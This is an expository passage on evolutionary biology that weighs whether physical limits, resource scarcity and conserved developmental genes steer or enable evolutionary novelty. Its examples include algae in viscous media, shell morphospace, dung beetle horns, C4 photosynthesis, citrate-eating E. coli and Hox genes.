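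In the model, cold and darkness reduced the growth of photosynthetic organisms at least 100-fold, and about 30,000-fold under the harshest assumptions. The drifting cell's maximum radius fell from about 0.006 to 0.00025 mm, while the swimming ball's minimum radius rose from about 0.0125 to 7 mm. Scarce food caused this divergence. Under the usual assumption about how strongly cold slows metabolism, cold alone would have lowered the ball's minimum radius.

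The ball is hypothetical, and the model omits the genes and signals needed to coordinate its cells. The model also gives a minimum size without explaining how a lineage could reach it. Once the ice came, balls that had been just large enough to survive would have had to grow several hundred times wider before they starved.

Carl Simpson, who helped develop the model, had proposed in 2021 that the viscosity of cold seawater was itself important. He and others tested this in *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* (Halling, Goodson and colleagues, 2026). They placed a single-celled green alga, *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, at the centre of a dish. The liquid was about twice as thick in the middle ring as at the centre, and four times as thick in the outer ring. After 30 days, or about 70 generations, the thicker rings contained swimming colonies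 of four and eight cells. They also contained small single cells and large clumps, neither of which swam.

Single cells swam at about 11 micrometres per second in the thin liquid but only 2 micrometres per second in the thickest. Colonies averaged about 15 micrometres per second in both thicker liquids, though the team tracked only 15 colonies. Algae placed directly in thick liquid for about seven generations did not form swimming colonies, and the evolved colonies persisted for 70 generations after they were returned to thin liquid.

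This experiment comes close to testing the claim that physical constraints can enable new forms, because new forms appeared where thicker liquid made swimming harder. But the algae in the outer rings had also spread across the dish, which could explain part of the difference. The experiment also left out cold and scarcity. The alga has multicellular relatives, so it may form colonies unusually easily.

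Applying these results to the history of life is still conjecture. DNA estimates place the origin of animals before the glaciations, but the earliest candidate fossils come from between them or later. *Physical explanations in evolutionary biology* notes that researchers also disagree about whether ice completely covered the equator or left open water there.

The history of oxygen is disputed too. Bozdag and colleagues (2021) suggest that low oxygen kept multicellular organisms small for about a billion years, until oxygen levels rose between 800 and 550 million years ago. Halling and colleagues place the main rise after the early diversification of animals, which is too late to explain the origin of animals.

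### Layers and cavities from sticky cells

The biologist Stuart Newman and colleagues argue that physical forces produced many of the first animal forms, and that genes later made those forms develop more reliably. They start with a lump of cells that stick together but can still move past one another, like the molecules in a drop of liquid. Surface tension pulls such a lump into a ball.

Genes affect how sticky cells are, and differences in stickiness can then create layers that no gene needs to specify. Suppose two dark cells bind with a strength of 4, two pale cells with a strength of 1, and a dark cell and a pale one with a strength of 2. Two mixed pairs have a total strength of 4, but rearranging them into a dark pair and a pale pair raises the total to 5. Cells that move around and settle where they bind most strongly will therefore separate, with the dark ones in the middle and the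 pale ones around them. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes a computer model of this kind, in which cells swap places when that lowers the total energy.

Cavities can form in a similar way if cells are sticky on only part of their surface and their non-sticky sides face a shared space. Segments can form if activating and inhibiting substances spread through a tissue, as in Turing's model of pattern formation, and divide it into bands with different stickiness. Newman and colleagues call each such combination of molecules and a physical process a dynamical patterning module.

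Critics reply that genes were involved from the start. Animals share many signalling molecules and proteins that switch genes on and off with one another, and some with their single-celled relatives. Newman's side largely accepts this. *Inherency of Form and Function in Animal Development and Evolution* attributes hollow, layered and elongated bodies directly to physical forces in animal tissue, but says that new genes were needed to make such tissue. *Dynamical Patterning Modules, Biogeneric Materials, and the Evolution of Multicellular Plants* says that physics and genetics always shape an organism together.

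The remaining dispute is about the order of events and the role of selection. Cell sorting shows that layers can arise without detailed genetic instructions, but not that the first animals acquired them that way. Snowflake yeast cannot settle the matter, because its cells are fixed to their neighbours and cannot change places. If Newman is right, physics made early animals more likely to take certain forms, but selection would still have determined which of those forms lasted.

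### Empty regions among the shells

Physical explanations must also account for forms that are missing. In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup programmed a computer to draw coiled shells from a few numbers. One is the factor W by which the spiral expands in each full turn. Another, D, is the distance from the axis to the inner edge of the shell's tube, divided by the distance to its outer edge. A third determines how far the coil moves along its axis, which turns a flat spiral into a snail-like spire. Real shells cluster in a few regions of the space of shapes these numbers define, and much of that space is empty.

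For flat spirals, successive turns overlap if W is less than 1/D. If D is 0.4, a shell that doubles in each turn has overlapping turns, but one that triples has a gap between them. Most ammonites, extinct relatives of squid, had turns that touched or overlapped, which probably made their shells stronger and saved material. But some ammonites evolved open coils, so shells in the sparsely filled region could evolve.

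How empty the space looks also depends on the scale used to draw it. A clam's shell can expand by a factor of thousands in what would be a single turn, while most snail shells expand by a factor of much less than ten. Clam-like shells would take up nearly all of the space on a linear scale, but much less of it on a logarithmic one.

### How much of the possible range life uses

Dera and colleagues extended the question to all major groups of living things, including bacteria, fungi, plants and animals. They reduced 944 specimens from 839 species to black silhouettes, and thinned each silhouette to a stick figure of lines running through its middle. They took two measurements of each silhouette and two of each stick figure, so every organism is a point in a four-dimensional space.

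The first measurement is fractal dimension, which describes how thoroughly a shape fills space. The researchers lay grids over the picture and count the boxes that contain part of the shape. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the count for a straight line (dimension 1) and quadruples it for a filled square (dimension 2). A shape whose count triples has a dimension of about 1.6.

The other measurement, lacunarity, describes how unevenly the shape is spread. For each grid, it is the standard deviation of black pixels per box divided by the mean, then squared. Four boxes with five pixels each have a lacunarity of 0. If one of the four has all 20 pixels, the lacunarity is 3.

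For comparison, the team produced 15,389 artificial shapes with a formula and drawing software, adjusting them to fill gaps in the space and extend its edges. Living things covered only 0.04% of the range of the artificial shapes, with a standard deviation of 0.04%. The shapes missing from nature mostly combine a dense mass with long, thin, sparse parts.

The percentage makes life's share look smaller than it is, because it compares generalised variances, which scale as the square of a volume. In four dimensions, a cloud of points 38% as wide as another in every direction has only about 0.04% of its generalised variance. Taking the square root gives a share of about 2% by volume. The share also depends on which artificial shapes the team drew. Dera and colleagues think even 0.04% is probably too high, because other methods could produce still stranger shapes.

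They propose physical, metabolic and developmental causes for the gaps, but they did not measure the effect of each. Their argument rests mainly on body size. Surface tension favours round cells at the smallest scales, while gravity makes large round bodies likely to collapse on land. Metabolism should favour longer, flatter or more branched shapes as bodies grow, because these shapes have more surface for their volume. The data broadly follow these trends, and the largest organisms in the sample are mostly tree-like. But compact bodies occur at almost every size below 10 metres, probably thanks to hearts, guts and gills. That supports the compatibility claim, since compact bodies continued to evolve under the same laws.

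Dera and colleagues base their developmental explanation for the gaps on the bias towards simple forms that Johnston and colleagues found in molecules and models. The silhouettes don't test this explanation. A shape might be absent because it is hard to develop, because its thin parts would break, or because it offers no advantage.

### Impossible, useless or not yet reached

The fossil record shows that a kind of shape can be absent for a very long time before any organism evolves it. The most uneven silhouettes belong to single-celled organisms about a tenth of a millimetre across, with small bodies and long, thin spines or threads. Many of them have mineral skeletons, and the earliest firm evidence of such skeletons in one of their main groups is about 750 million years old. A billion years ago, these shapes might have seemed impossible to an observer, although organisms only lacked a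 suitable material. Dense roots with sparse branches became common only after plants moved onto land.

Some shapes are probably impossible for living things. For example, a limb made of cells cannot be thinner than the machinery inside a cell. In most other cases, the best test is to make the missing form and see how it fares. Bozdag and colleagues did this with yeast in 2021. Yeast engineered to form large clusters grew and reproduced at intermediate oxygen, and lost only when they had to compete with small clusters. This suggests that competition, rather than an inability to form large clusters, kept oxygen-dependent populations from evolving them in 145 days at that oxygen level.

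## Scarce resources and trade-offs

A shortage of oxygen kept some yeast clusters small, but shortages can also favour new traits. If growing body parts compete for material, selection may favour growing a part that uses a lot of it where this does the least harm. If a raw material runs short, selection may favour a process that wastes less of it. If competitors have taken the usual food, an organism can benefit from using something they leave. Biologists have studied these possibilities in the horns of dung beetles, photosynthesis in plants and bacteria in a flask.

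### Horns that cost eyes, antennae or wings

Dung beetles of the genus *Onthophagus* grow horns on the front of the head, the back of the head or the thorax (the middle part of the body), depending on the species. In most species only the males have large horns, which they use to keep rivals out of tunnels containing females.

A beetle grows its horns after the larva has stopped eating, so horns, eyes, wings and legs must all come from one fixed store of food. In *Developmental biology, evolution competition among body parts* (1998), Frederik Nijhout and Douglas Emlen tested whether these parts compete. They treated male larvae with a hormone that left them with short horns or none, and these males grew larger eyes than untreated males of the same size. Treated females, which have no horns, had normal eyes, so the hormone did not enlarge eyes directly. Nijhout and Emlen also report that the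 trade-off is partly genetic, since genes for larger horns tend to come with smaller eyes. In a butterfly, removing the developing hindwings made the forewings grow larger.

In *Costs and the Diversification of Exaggerated Animal Structures* (2001), Emlen argued that trade-offs between horns and nearby body parts help explain why beetle horns grow in different places. Horns block tunnels wherever they grow, so this use explains their size but not their position. He measured three species and found that horns mainly reduced the parts closest to them. Horns at the front of the head reduced antenna weight by up to 25%, horns at the back of the head reduced eye area by up to 20%, and horns on the thorax reduced wing weight by up to 28%. In the species with thoracic horns, the females have the large horns, and only they showed the trade-off.

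Dung beetles that fly at night need large eyes, so horns at the back of the head should be a greater disadvantage to them than to species that fly by day. Emlen tested this prediction in 74 nocturnal and 87 daytime species.

| Position of large horns | Nocturnal species | Daytime species |
|---|---|---|
| Back of the head | 24% | 57% |
| Front of the head | 19% | 16% |
| Thorax | 22% | 23% |

Only horns at the back of the head differed clearly between the two groups, as he had predicted. His test treated every species as independent, but related species may share horns inherited from a common ancestor. This is less of a problem if horns change often. In *Diversity in the Weapons of Sexual Selection*, Emlen, Marangelo and colleagues found more than 25 separate gains and losses of five horn types in a small sample of the genus.

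Emlen notes that competition for hormones or growth factors could produce the trade-off even without a shortage of food. The trade-off is also not universal. *Evaluating the costs of a sexually selected weapon* found that the giant horns of a rhinoceros beetle neither stunted other parts nor reduced survival. In another dung beetle, according to *Adaptative Variation in a Neotropical Dung Beetle*, the horns on the head vary with the shape of the wings, even though the two are not next to each other.

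The evidence therefore supports steering, since trade-offs probably influenced where horns grew, while fights over mates favoured having them. Emlen suggests that selection to reduce these trade-offs might also favour new horn positions, which would be a form of enabling. Comparing the variety of horns in groups with severe and mild trade-offs could test that.

### A less wasteful way to capture carbon

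Plants make sugar with the help of Rubisco, an enzyme that captures carbon dioxide. Rubisco sometimes captures oxygen instead, and the plant then has to salvage the product. This salvage process, photorespiration, uses energy and releases one molecule of carbon dioxide for every two of oxygen captured. If Rubisco captures 30 molecules of oxygen for every 100 of carbon dioxide, the plant loses 15 of those 100. If the carbon dioxide around the enzyme then falls by half, the ratio doubles to 60 per 100 and the loss rises to 30.

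Most plants capture carbon with Rubisco alone. They are called C3 plants because their first product has three carbon atoms. C4 plants first capture carbon in the outer cells of the leaf with a different enzyme, PEPC, which does not react with oxygen. The product, an acid with four carbon atoms, moves to a ring of cells around the leaf vein, called the bundle sheath, and releases its carbon dioxide there. The carbon dioxide in those cells is concentrated, so Rubisco rarely reacts with oxygen.

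This pump uses energy, so it benefits a plant only when photorespiration causes large losses, as in warm conditions with little carbon dioxide. Biologists therefore link the origin of C4 plants to a fall in atmospheric carbon dioxide roughly 30 million years ago. *Phenotypic landscape inference reveals multiple evolutionary paths to C4 photosynthesis* (Williams, Johnston and colleagues, 2013) reports that at least 60 lineages evolved this pathway separately.

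A pump with so many parts seems useless until it is complete, but each step can bring its own benefit:

1. Leaf veins move closer together, and the bundle sheath cells begin to photosynthesise.
2. The step of photorespiration that releases carbon dioxide becomes confined to the bundle sheath, where Rubisco can recapture some of the gas.
3. That change also leaves nitrogen in the bundle sheath. Enzymes that return it to the outer cells can carry carbon the other way.
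4. More PEPC in the outer cells turns this exchange into a pump, and Rubisco becomes concentrated in the bundle sheath.

In 2013 David Heckmann and colleagues modelled this path, using the rate of carbon capture as the measure of fitness. *Evolution of C4 photosynthesis predicted by constraint-based modelling* explains that their model represented the whole C4 cycle by PEPC alone and started from a C3 plant that already had suitable leaf anatomy. Each later step raised fitness, so the landscape resembled Mount Fuji, with a steady climb to a single peak.

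The evolution of C4 photosynthesis depends on that starting anatomy. *Upregulation of C4 characteristics does not consistently improve photosynthetic performance* describes crosses between C3, intermediate and C4 plants of one grass species. Hybrids of C3 and C4 plants used low levels of carbon dioxide less efficiently than either parent. Hybrids of intermediate and C4 plants did better than their intermediate parent and about as well as C4 plants. Hybrids combine many changes at once, so they are only a rough substitute for ancestors, but the results are consistent with C4 evolution being difficult at first and easy later.

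Williams and colleagues studied 16 traits in 18 lineages and found four main routes to C4, with a flexible order of steps. The first changes on these routes were unrelated to photosynthesis, so a shortage of carbon dioxide may not have caused them. *Phylogeny and the inference of evolutionary trajectories* points out that neither this study nor Heckmann's accounted for the plants' family tree. The family tree also matters for the count of 60. *The inevitability of C4 photosynthesis* argues that many C4 lineages cluster on branches whose common ancestor was probably already more likely to evolve C4.

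C4 photosynthesis is still the best case here for scarcity enabling a particular innovation, because its carbon dioxide pump would mostly waste energy if the air were rich in carbon dioxide. This doesn't show that plants as a whole produced more novelty when carbon dioxide was scarce.

### Bacteria that began to eat citrate

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold (about 6.6 doublings) before the glucose they feed on runs out. The team freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them.

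The liquid also contains about twenty times as much citrate as glucose by weight. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell but normally cannot bring it in when oxygen is present. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the large dose to a 1940s recipe for a different kind of experiment.

For more than 30,000 generations no population used the citrate, although most single-letter mutations had occurred many times in each. In January 2003 one flask turned unusually cloudy. The team suspected contamination, threw the population away and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. The restarted culture turned cloudy in April, and DNA tests later confirmed that the bacteria belonged to the experiment. Weak citrate users had appeared by generation 31,500, and the population grew several times larger once their descendants used citrate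 better.

Either the bacteria had needed one extraordinarily rare mutation to use citrate, or earlier mutations had made the last step possible. In 2008, Zachary Blount and his colleagues published a test of these explanations, in which they revived bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again. If a single rare mutation were enough, bacteria from any generation should have been equally likely to produce it. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations. Across all the replays, 270 starting strains produced 17 citrate-using mutants, all from strains of generation 20,000 or later.

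Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, identified the final mutation. It duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, placing a copy of a citrate transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The ancestor already had the gene, but it was inactive in oxygen.

The new ability was very weak at first. The researchers engineered one copy of the new arrangement into a strain from generation 32,000 that could not use citrate. The engineered strain took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, but the experiment allows only 24 hours between transfers. It still had a 1% advantage over its parent. Later bacteria carried more copies, and a strain engineered with many copies grew well on citrate. The same copies worked poorly in the ancestor, which shows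 that earlier mutations had made the transporter more useful.

At least one of those mutations came from adapting to another leftover, acetate, which *E. coli* releases as it consumes glucose and can feed on afterwards. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, explain that a mutation in the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase improved growth on acetate and prepared the cells to use citrate. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, found that the same gene mutated further after citrate use had evolved.

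Competition also affected the timing. Early in the experiment, bacteria that had become much better at growing on glucose would probably have displaced a weak citrate user. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the innovation depended on a lineage keeping its potential to evolve citrate use until this competition eased.

Scarce glucose made citrate worth using, but scarcity was not enough to produce the innovation. The other eleven populations faced the same shortage and could not use citrate even after 70,000 generations. The experiment also had no matching populations with plentiful glucose, so it cannot show whether scarcity made the innovation more likely. The successful lineage gained access to a large, unused supply of food, which many resource-poor environments lack.

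Even this lineage did not adapt fully. In 2020 Blount and colleagues reported on citrate users that had evolved for 2,500 generations with citrate as their only food. The evolved cells grew faster than their ancestors, but the citrate users the team examined had high rates of cell death. In the original flask, a lineage unable to use citrate survived beside the new one for about 10,000 generations before dying out.

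### Fewer mutations and less time

Scarcity also reduces the supply of new mutations. The glucose in Lenski's flasks initially supported about 500 million cells per population. A tenth as much glucose would support roughly a tenth as many cells, which would produce a tenth as many mutations. By Schaper and Louis's formula, the wait for a given new form would then be ten times as long.

A severe shortage may wipe out a population before a useful mutation appears. Suppose a population of one million shrinks by 1% each generation, and one birth in 10 million carries a mutation that could save it. About 100 million individuals will live before the population disappears, so about ten should carry the mutation. If the population halves each generation instead, only about two million will live. The expected number of carriers is then 0.2, so the population will probably die out without one.

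The survivors of a shortage may also have few ways to adapt. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that separate populations kept for long periods without new food evolved in very similar ways. Scarcity strongly influenced their evolution, but towards less variety among populations.

### Did energy keep bacteria simple?

Energy may have limited novelty on a much larger scale. Animals, plants and fungi are eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus and usually mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. Bacteria have neither, and most have stayed small and single-celled. In 2010 Nick Lane and William Martin proposed that bacteria have too little energy per gene to support large, complex genomes. Their data covered 55 species without nuclei and 12 eukaryotes, according to *Revisiting the hypothesis of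 an energetic barrier to genome complexity*.

Bacteria generate energy across their cell membrane. *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* argues that a large cell needs many copies of its genes near the membrane to control this process. Mitochondria descend from bacteria but have lost most of their genes, so they can do the same job with far less DNA. The paper compares a giant bacterium with an amoeba, assuming that each has 100 billion letters of DNA and needs 26,000 local copies of the controlling genome. With a bacterial genome of 3.8 million letters, the copies would take up 98.8 billion letters, nearly the whole supply. With a mitochondrial genome of 30,000 letters, they would take up 0.78 billion, leaving more than 99% of the DNA free to evolve. But the paper also notes that eukaryotes, which include amoebas, have on average about 500 times as much DNA as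 bacteria and similar cells, and only four times as many genes.

Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov objected in 2015 that the relevant measure is a gene's share of the cell's whole energy budget. That share falls as cells get larger, and they found no sudden change between bacteria and eukaryotes. They also stressed population size, because selection can outweigh chance and remove an extra gene only if the gene slows growth by more than roughly one divided by the effective population size. If an extra gene slows a bacterium's growth by one part in 10,000, selection will remove it from a population of 100 million. If it slows a larger cell's growth by one part in 10 million, in a population of one million, its fate depends mostly on chance. On this account, extra DNA built up in eukaryotes because selection was too weak to remove it, and some of it later became useful.

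The dispute then turned to the data. *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, a reply from the Lane–Martin side, checked 80 of the 246 values in a later paper by Lynch and Marinov. More than half of those 80 differed from the cited sources or did not appear in them. The reply did not dispute the overall trend that Lynch and Marinov inferred, and errors in their data do not show that the energy hypothesis is correct.

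*Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* tested the hypothesis on a larger data set and accounted for cell size and shared ancestry. The energy gap between the two groups shrank, and energy per gene explained little of the difference in their genomes. This weakens Lane and Martin's case but doesn't rule it out. Energy may also be the wrong resource to measure in some organisms. *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size* calculates how much nitrogen and phosphorus drifting algae need for their genes. These nutrients can run short even when sunlight is plentiful.

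## Fixed body plans and the reuse of old parts

Most animal body plans are more than 500 million years old. A body plan is the arrangement of main parts that a large group of animals shares. Arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives), for example, have segmented bodies with jointed limbs. Davidson and Erwin (2006) note in *Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans* that almost every phylum, the broadest kind of animal group, had its body plan by the early Cambrian, about 510 million years ago. Insects, dinosaurs and four-limbed vertebrates appeared later, as variations on existing plans.

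### Genes that mark position

An embryo has to develop differently at its head, middle and tail. In most animals, Hox genes mark these regions. Each Hox gene is active along a particular stretch of the body and makes a transcription factor that controls many other genes there. In vertebrates, for instance, bone-forming cells grow ribs in the chest but not in the neck because different Hox genes are active in the two places.

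The Hox gene *Ultrabithorax* (*Ubx*) is active where insects grow their second pair of wings. In flies, that pair has become two small balancing organs, and a fly without *Ubx* activity there grows a second pair of full wings instead. A beetle's front wings are hard covers, and a beetle without *Ubx* activity grows a second pair of covers. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2025), in *A simple model reveals why complex evolutionary innovations follow predictable paths*, use this case to distinguish a part's identity from its state. *Ubx* gives the part its identity as a hindwing, and other genes determine its state, meaning what a hindwing looks like in that species.

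The genes themselves have changed little. *Evolution of the insect Hox gene cluster* (Mulhair and Holland, 2024) examined the genomes of 243 insect species and found that every species had all eight of the Hox genes that mark position, with only two possible cases of an extra copy. Hox genes usually sit in a row on the chromosome, in the same order as the body regions they mark, and insects have mostly kept that order. The three genes for the rear of the body were in the same order in all 243 species.

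The front end of the row has been less stable. In all 124 butterflies and moths in the sample, the first gene had separated from the rest, and in most of them it had moved to the far end. These insects still have an ordinary insect body, so that body doesn't require an unbroken row. Two other genes in the row no longer mark position. One helps divide the embryo into segments, and the other, *zen*, helps form the membranes around it. *Zen* has also multiplied, reaching 118 copies in one fly, though nobody knows how many work.

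Evolution has also changed where Hox genes act and what they do there. Water striders row across ponds with long middle legs and steer with shorter hind legs. Khila, Abouheif and Rowe (2009) found in *Evolution of a Novel Appendage Ground Plan in Water Striders* that the Hox gene *Ubx* is active in both pairs. In related insects, it lengthens the hind legs. In water striders, it has also become active in the middle legs, where it has kept this lengthening effect, but it now shortens the hind legs.

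### Kernels

Hox genes act within larger networks of genes that regulate one another. Davidson and Erwin argue that some parts of these networks, which they call kernels, can hardly change. A kernel is a small group of regulatory genes that marks out where a particular organ will form, and each gene depends on the products of several others.

Suppose genes A, B and C each stay on only if the other two are on. A mutation that disables A also shuts down B and C, and the organ they help build never starts to form. A mutation in a gene for a digestive enzyme affects digestion, but the gut still forms. Davidson and Erwin therefore expect small changes to accumulate at the ends of the network, where genes carry out the last steps in making skin, muscle or enzymes. They attribute most of the larger changes in the fossil record to the middle of the network, which contains switches, including many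 Hox genes, and a few signalling systems that embryos reuse for different purposes.

They give two examples of kernels. Sea urchins and starfish share a circuit that starts gut development, although their last common ancestor lived about half a billion years ago. Flies and vertebrates share part of a circuit that starts heart development, although their hearts are very different. Losing any one gene from either circuit severely disrupts the organ.

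*Systematic comparison of sea urchin and sea star developmental gene regulatory networks* (Cary, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea by mapping 42 genes in sea star embryos and comparing them with the sea urchin network. The densely connected circuits, or kernels, matched, but much of the wiring around them did not. While the kernels stayed the same, sea urchins gained a gene that sea stars lack, *pmar1*, which acts very early in development. It helped change how cells use one of their signals. In sea stars, neighbouring cells use the signal to push each other into different roles, which divides a uniform patch of tissue into two cell types, whereas in sea urchins one group of cells uses it to direct the cells next to it.

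This supports the claim that kernels are stable, but Cary and colleagues say it remains unclear whether dense wiring makes a circuit stable or results from its stability. The fossil pattern is also open to dispute. *At the Origin of Animals* argues that biologists have no objective way to define a class or an order, which makes it hard to compare their numbers over time. Taxonomists reserve "phylum" for very deep branches of the family tree, so the lack of recent phyla is partly a product of classification. Small-scale variety could also arise before body plans had settled. Almost 600 genera of rather similar trilobites are known from about 10 million years of the early Cambrian.

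If Davidson and Erwin are right, kernels have steered evolution by confining later change to other parts of the network. Fixed body plans still allowed a great deal of novelty, including the insects and vertebrates that evolved afterwards. Nobody knows what would have evolved if kernels had been easier to change.

### Facilitated variation

In *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (2007), John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner make a bolder claim, that the fixed parts of animals have made new bodies easier to evolve. To turn a foreleg into a wing, evolution must change bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels, and they must still fit together at every stage. If each tissue needed its own mutations, selection would have to coordinate a long series of small steps. Their solution to this problem relies on three features of development.

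The first is a set of conserved core processes, such as how cells move, signal, contract and make tissue. About 79% of mouse genes have counterparts outside the chordates, the phylum that includes vertebrates. According to Gerhart and Kirschner, most new traits since the Cambrian have come from using these old processes in new combinations, places and amounts.

The second is weak linkage between a signal and the process it sets off. The process is ready to run but inhibits itself, and the signal only removes the inhibition. In an early vertebrate embryo, for example, cells that could form the nervous system send one another an inhibitory signal that prevents it. Nervous tissue develops when a nearby group of cells releases substances that block this inhibitory signal. This trigger contains almost no information about how to build a nervous system, so it can move or be replaced during evolution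 without a redesign of the response. Similarly, temperature determines sex in some reptiles and chromosomes in others, but the machinery that follows is much the same.

The third is exploratory growth, in which the body produces more than it needs and keeps what proves useful. For example, many nerve fibres grow outwards. Those that happen to reach a muscle or another target receive a protein that preserves them, and the rest shrink back.

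A limb combines all three. The early limb bud contains only the cells that will form bone and the deeper layer of the skin. Suppose a mutation lengthens the finger bones:

1. Muscle cells migrate into the bud from the trunk and take up positions in response to signals from the bone and skin, wherever those now are.
2. Nerve fibres grow into the bud, and those that meet a muscle survive.
3. Cells that are short of oxygen release a signal that makes nearby blood vessels grow towards them.

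The longer fingers therefore get working muscles, nerves and a blood supply without any further mutation. Jiang and colleagues mention a possible case in bats, where changes in a DNA sequence that controls *Prx1* made the gene more active in the growing forelimb and lengthened the bones.

The best experimental evidence that Gerhart and Kirschner describe comes from birds' beaks. Among Darwin's finches, embryos of a species with a deep, heavy beak make the signalling protein Bmp earlier and in larger amounts than embryos of a species with a slender beak. When Clifford Tabin's group added Bmp to the developing beaks of chicks, the chicks grew deep, broad beaks whose parts fitted together and joined the head properly. Raising the level of a second protein made the beak longer. So selection may not have had to adjust the upper beak, lower beak and skull separately.

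Critics doubt that the theory goes much beyond a collection of such cases. The web page *Marc Kirschner & John Gerhart (2005) The Plausibility of Life* quotes one critic who complains that Kirschner and Gerhart's earlier book gives few references to work by evolutionary biologists and promotes ideas "known to be wrong". Gerhart and Kirschner also ask whether the theory is testable or only a rationalisation after the fact. They accept any regulatory change that alters the use of core processes, however it arose. They also predict that biologists will find more examples of reuse, a prediction that was almost certain to come true.

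One of their riskier predictions is that when experimenters make a small regulatory change, the rest of the body should adjust and the animal should remain viable. The results in chicks matched this prediction, but a beak that no longer met the skull would have counted against the theory. Other researchers have derived narrower predictions. *Evolution of Social Insect Polyphenism Facilitated by the Sex Differentiation Cascade*, for example, proposes that the old genetic switches behind the differences between males and females helped social insects evolve distinct adult forms.

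Even if the theory is correct, it gives only limited support to the claim that constraint enables novelty. The limb example shows that flexible muscles and nerves make new limbs easier to evolve. It doesn't show that evolution also benefited from the genes behind them staying the same for half a billion years. Gerhart and Kirschner think these genes stayed the same because most changes to them are lethal. They think the flexibility evolved because it helped individuals cope with changing conditions, and that its benefit to later evolution was a by-product. To separate the effects of flexibility and constraint, biologists would need to compare lineages whose processes are equally flexible but differ in how freely they can evolve.

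### Where beetle horns came from

Dung beetle horns, whose growth leaves the beetle with smaller eyes, antennae or wings, once seemed to have no predecessor. *EST and microarray analysis of horn development in Onthophagus beetles* classed the horns as a novelty because they lack obvious homology to other insect outgrowths. Homology is a correspondence between parts due to shared ancestry, such as that between a bat's wing and a human arm. Serial homology is a correspondence between repeated parts of one body, such as arms and legs.

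Hu, Linz and Moczek (2019), in *Beetle horns evolved from wing serial homologs*, traced the horns on the thorax to tissue related to wings. An insect's thorax has three segments, and wings grow only on the second and third. The first has corresponding tissue, which in other beetles forms a ridge along the segment's edge. The researchers suspected that this tissue also produces the horn.

Researchers reduced the activity of each of six genes that insects need to make wings in three species of *Onthophagus* beetles. All six treatments stunted the wings, and five also disrupted the horn. Disrupted horns often grew as a pair of small bumps, which suggests that the single horn forms when tissue from the left and right sides fuses.

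The horn might still have acquired wing genes without coming from wing-related tissue. To test this, the team reduced the activity of *Scr*, the Hox gene that normally keeps the first segment free of wings. The segment grew wings, and the more complete they were, the less horn remained. But *Scr* might separately suppress wings and promote horns, which would give the same result. So in one species the researchers first removed the horn tissue with another treatment, which left the normal wings unharmed, and then reduced *Scr*. The extra wings were much smaller than when they reduced *Scr* alone, so the larger ones had evidently formed partly from tissue that would have become horn.

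The similarity between horns and wings fades as they develop. The activity of 41 wing genes in the horn differed markedly from their activity in the wings and the other wing-related parts. Across all 4,191 gene products whose levels differed between tissues, the wing-related tissues no longer grouped together.

Biologists disagree about whether a part with this ancestry counts as new. The most common definition requires a novelty to have no homology to any ancestral part, which seems to rule the horn out. Hu and colleagues reply that homology comes in layers, so it has become hard to say where it ends. Others want to separate novelty from homology completely, because everything new in evolution must come from something old. Peterson and Müller define a novelty as a switch from absent to present. The horn qualifies because the ancestors had the tissue and the genes but no horn. Peterson and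 Müller's criterion is more useful here because the no-homology definition would exclude more and more cases as biologists learn where parts come from.

Horns probably evolved many times among the scarab beetles, most of which have none. *Rhinoceros beetle horn development reveals deep parallels with dung beetles* found that rhinoceros and dung beetles use largely the same genes to make horns that seem to have evolved separately. This suggests that inherited genes steered evolution towards similar solutions. The evidence is weaker if nearly any outgrowth of an insect's body needs those genes.

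### A control region with a second use

Fingers and toes may also have begun with the reuse of a long stretch of DNA that controls several Hox genes. In mice, this region switches the genes on in the developing digits, and deleting it shuts them off there. Zebrafish have a matching region but no digits. *Co-option of an ancestral cloacal regulatory landscape during digit evolution* (Hintermann, Bolt and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting this region from zebrafish had only a modest, late effect on Hox activity in the fins. But the deletion turned off one Hox gene, *hoxd13a*, around the cloaca, the area where the gut and the urinary and reproductive tracts leave the body.

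Mice also use the region in the corresponding part of their bodies. Hintermann and colleagues conclude that it first served the cloaca and that four-limbed vertebrates later used it in digits as well. The deletions alone would also be consistent with the ancestors of zebrafish having once used it in fins and then lost that use. Neil Shubin, one of the researchers, told The New York Times (2025) that the exact changes that gave the region its new function remain a mystery.

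### Why repeated parts can specialise

Beetles could evolve a horn from wing-related tissue on one segment because they still had wings on the other two. Having many pairs of limbs gives crustaceans the same advantage, since one pair can evolve into claws while the animal still walks on the rest. According to *Multiple gene analyses of caligid copepods*, crustaceans have more specialised limbs than any other group of animals.

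The small crustacean *Parhyale* has feeding limbs, clawed limbs, forward-walking legs, backward-pointing legs, swimming limbs and limbs for holding on to surfaces. *Seeking Sense in the Hox Gene Cluster* matches each type to its own pattern of Hox activity. In the feeding limbs of the first thoracic segment, for instance, the Hox gene *Antp* is active but *Ubx* is not, while the clawed limbs behind them have high *Antp* activity and low *Ubx* activity. A segment that loses a Hox gene often takes on the pattern of the segment in front and grows that segment's type of limb.

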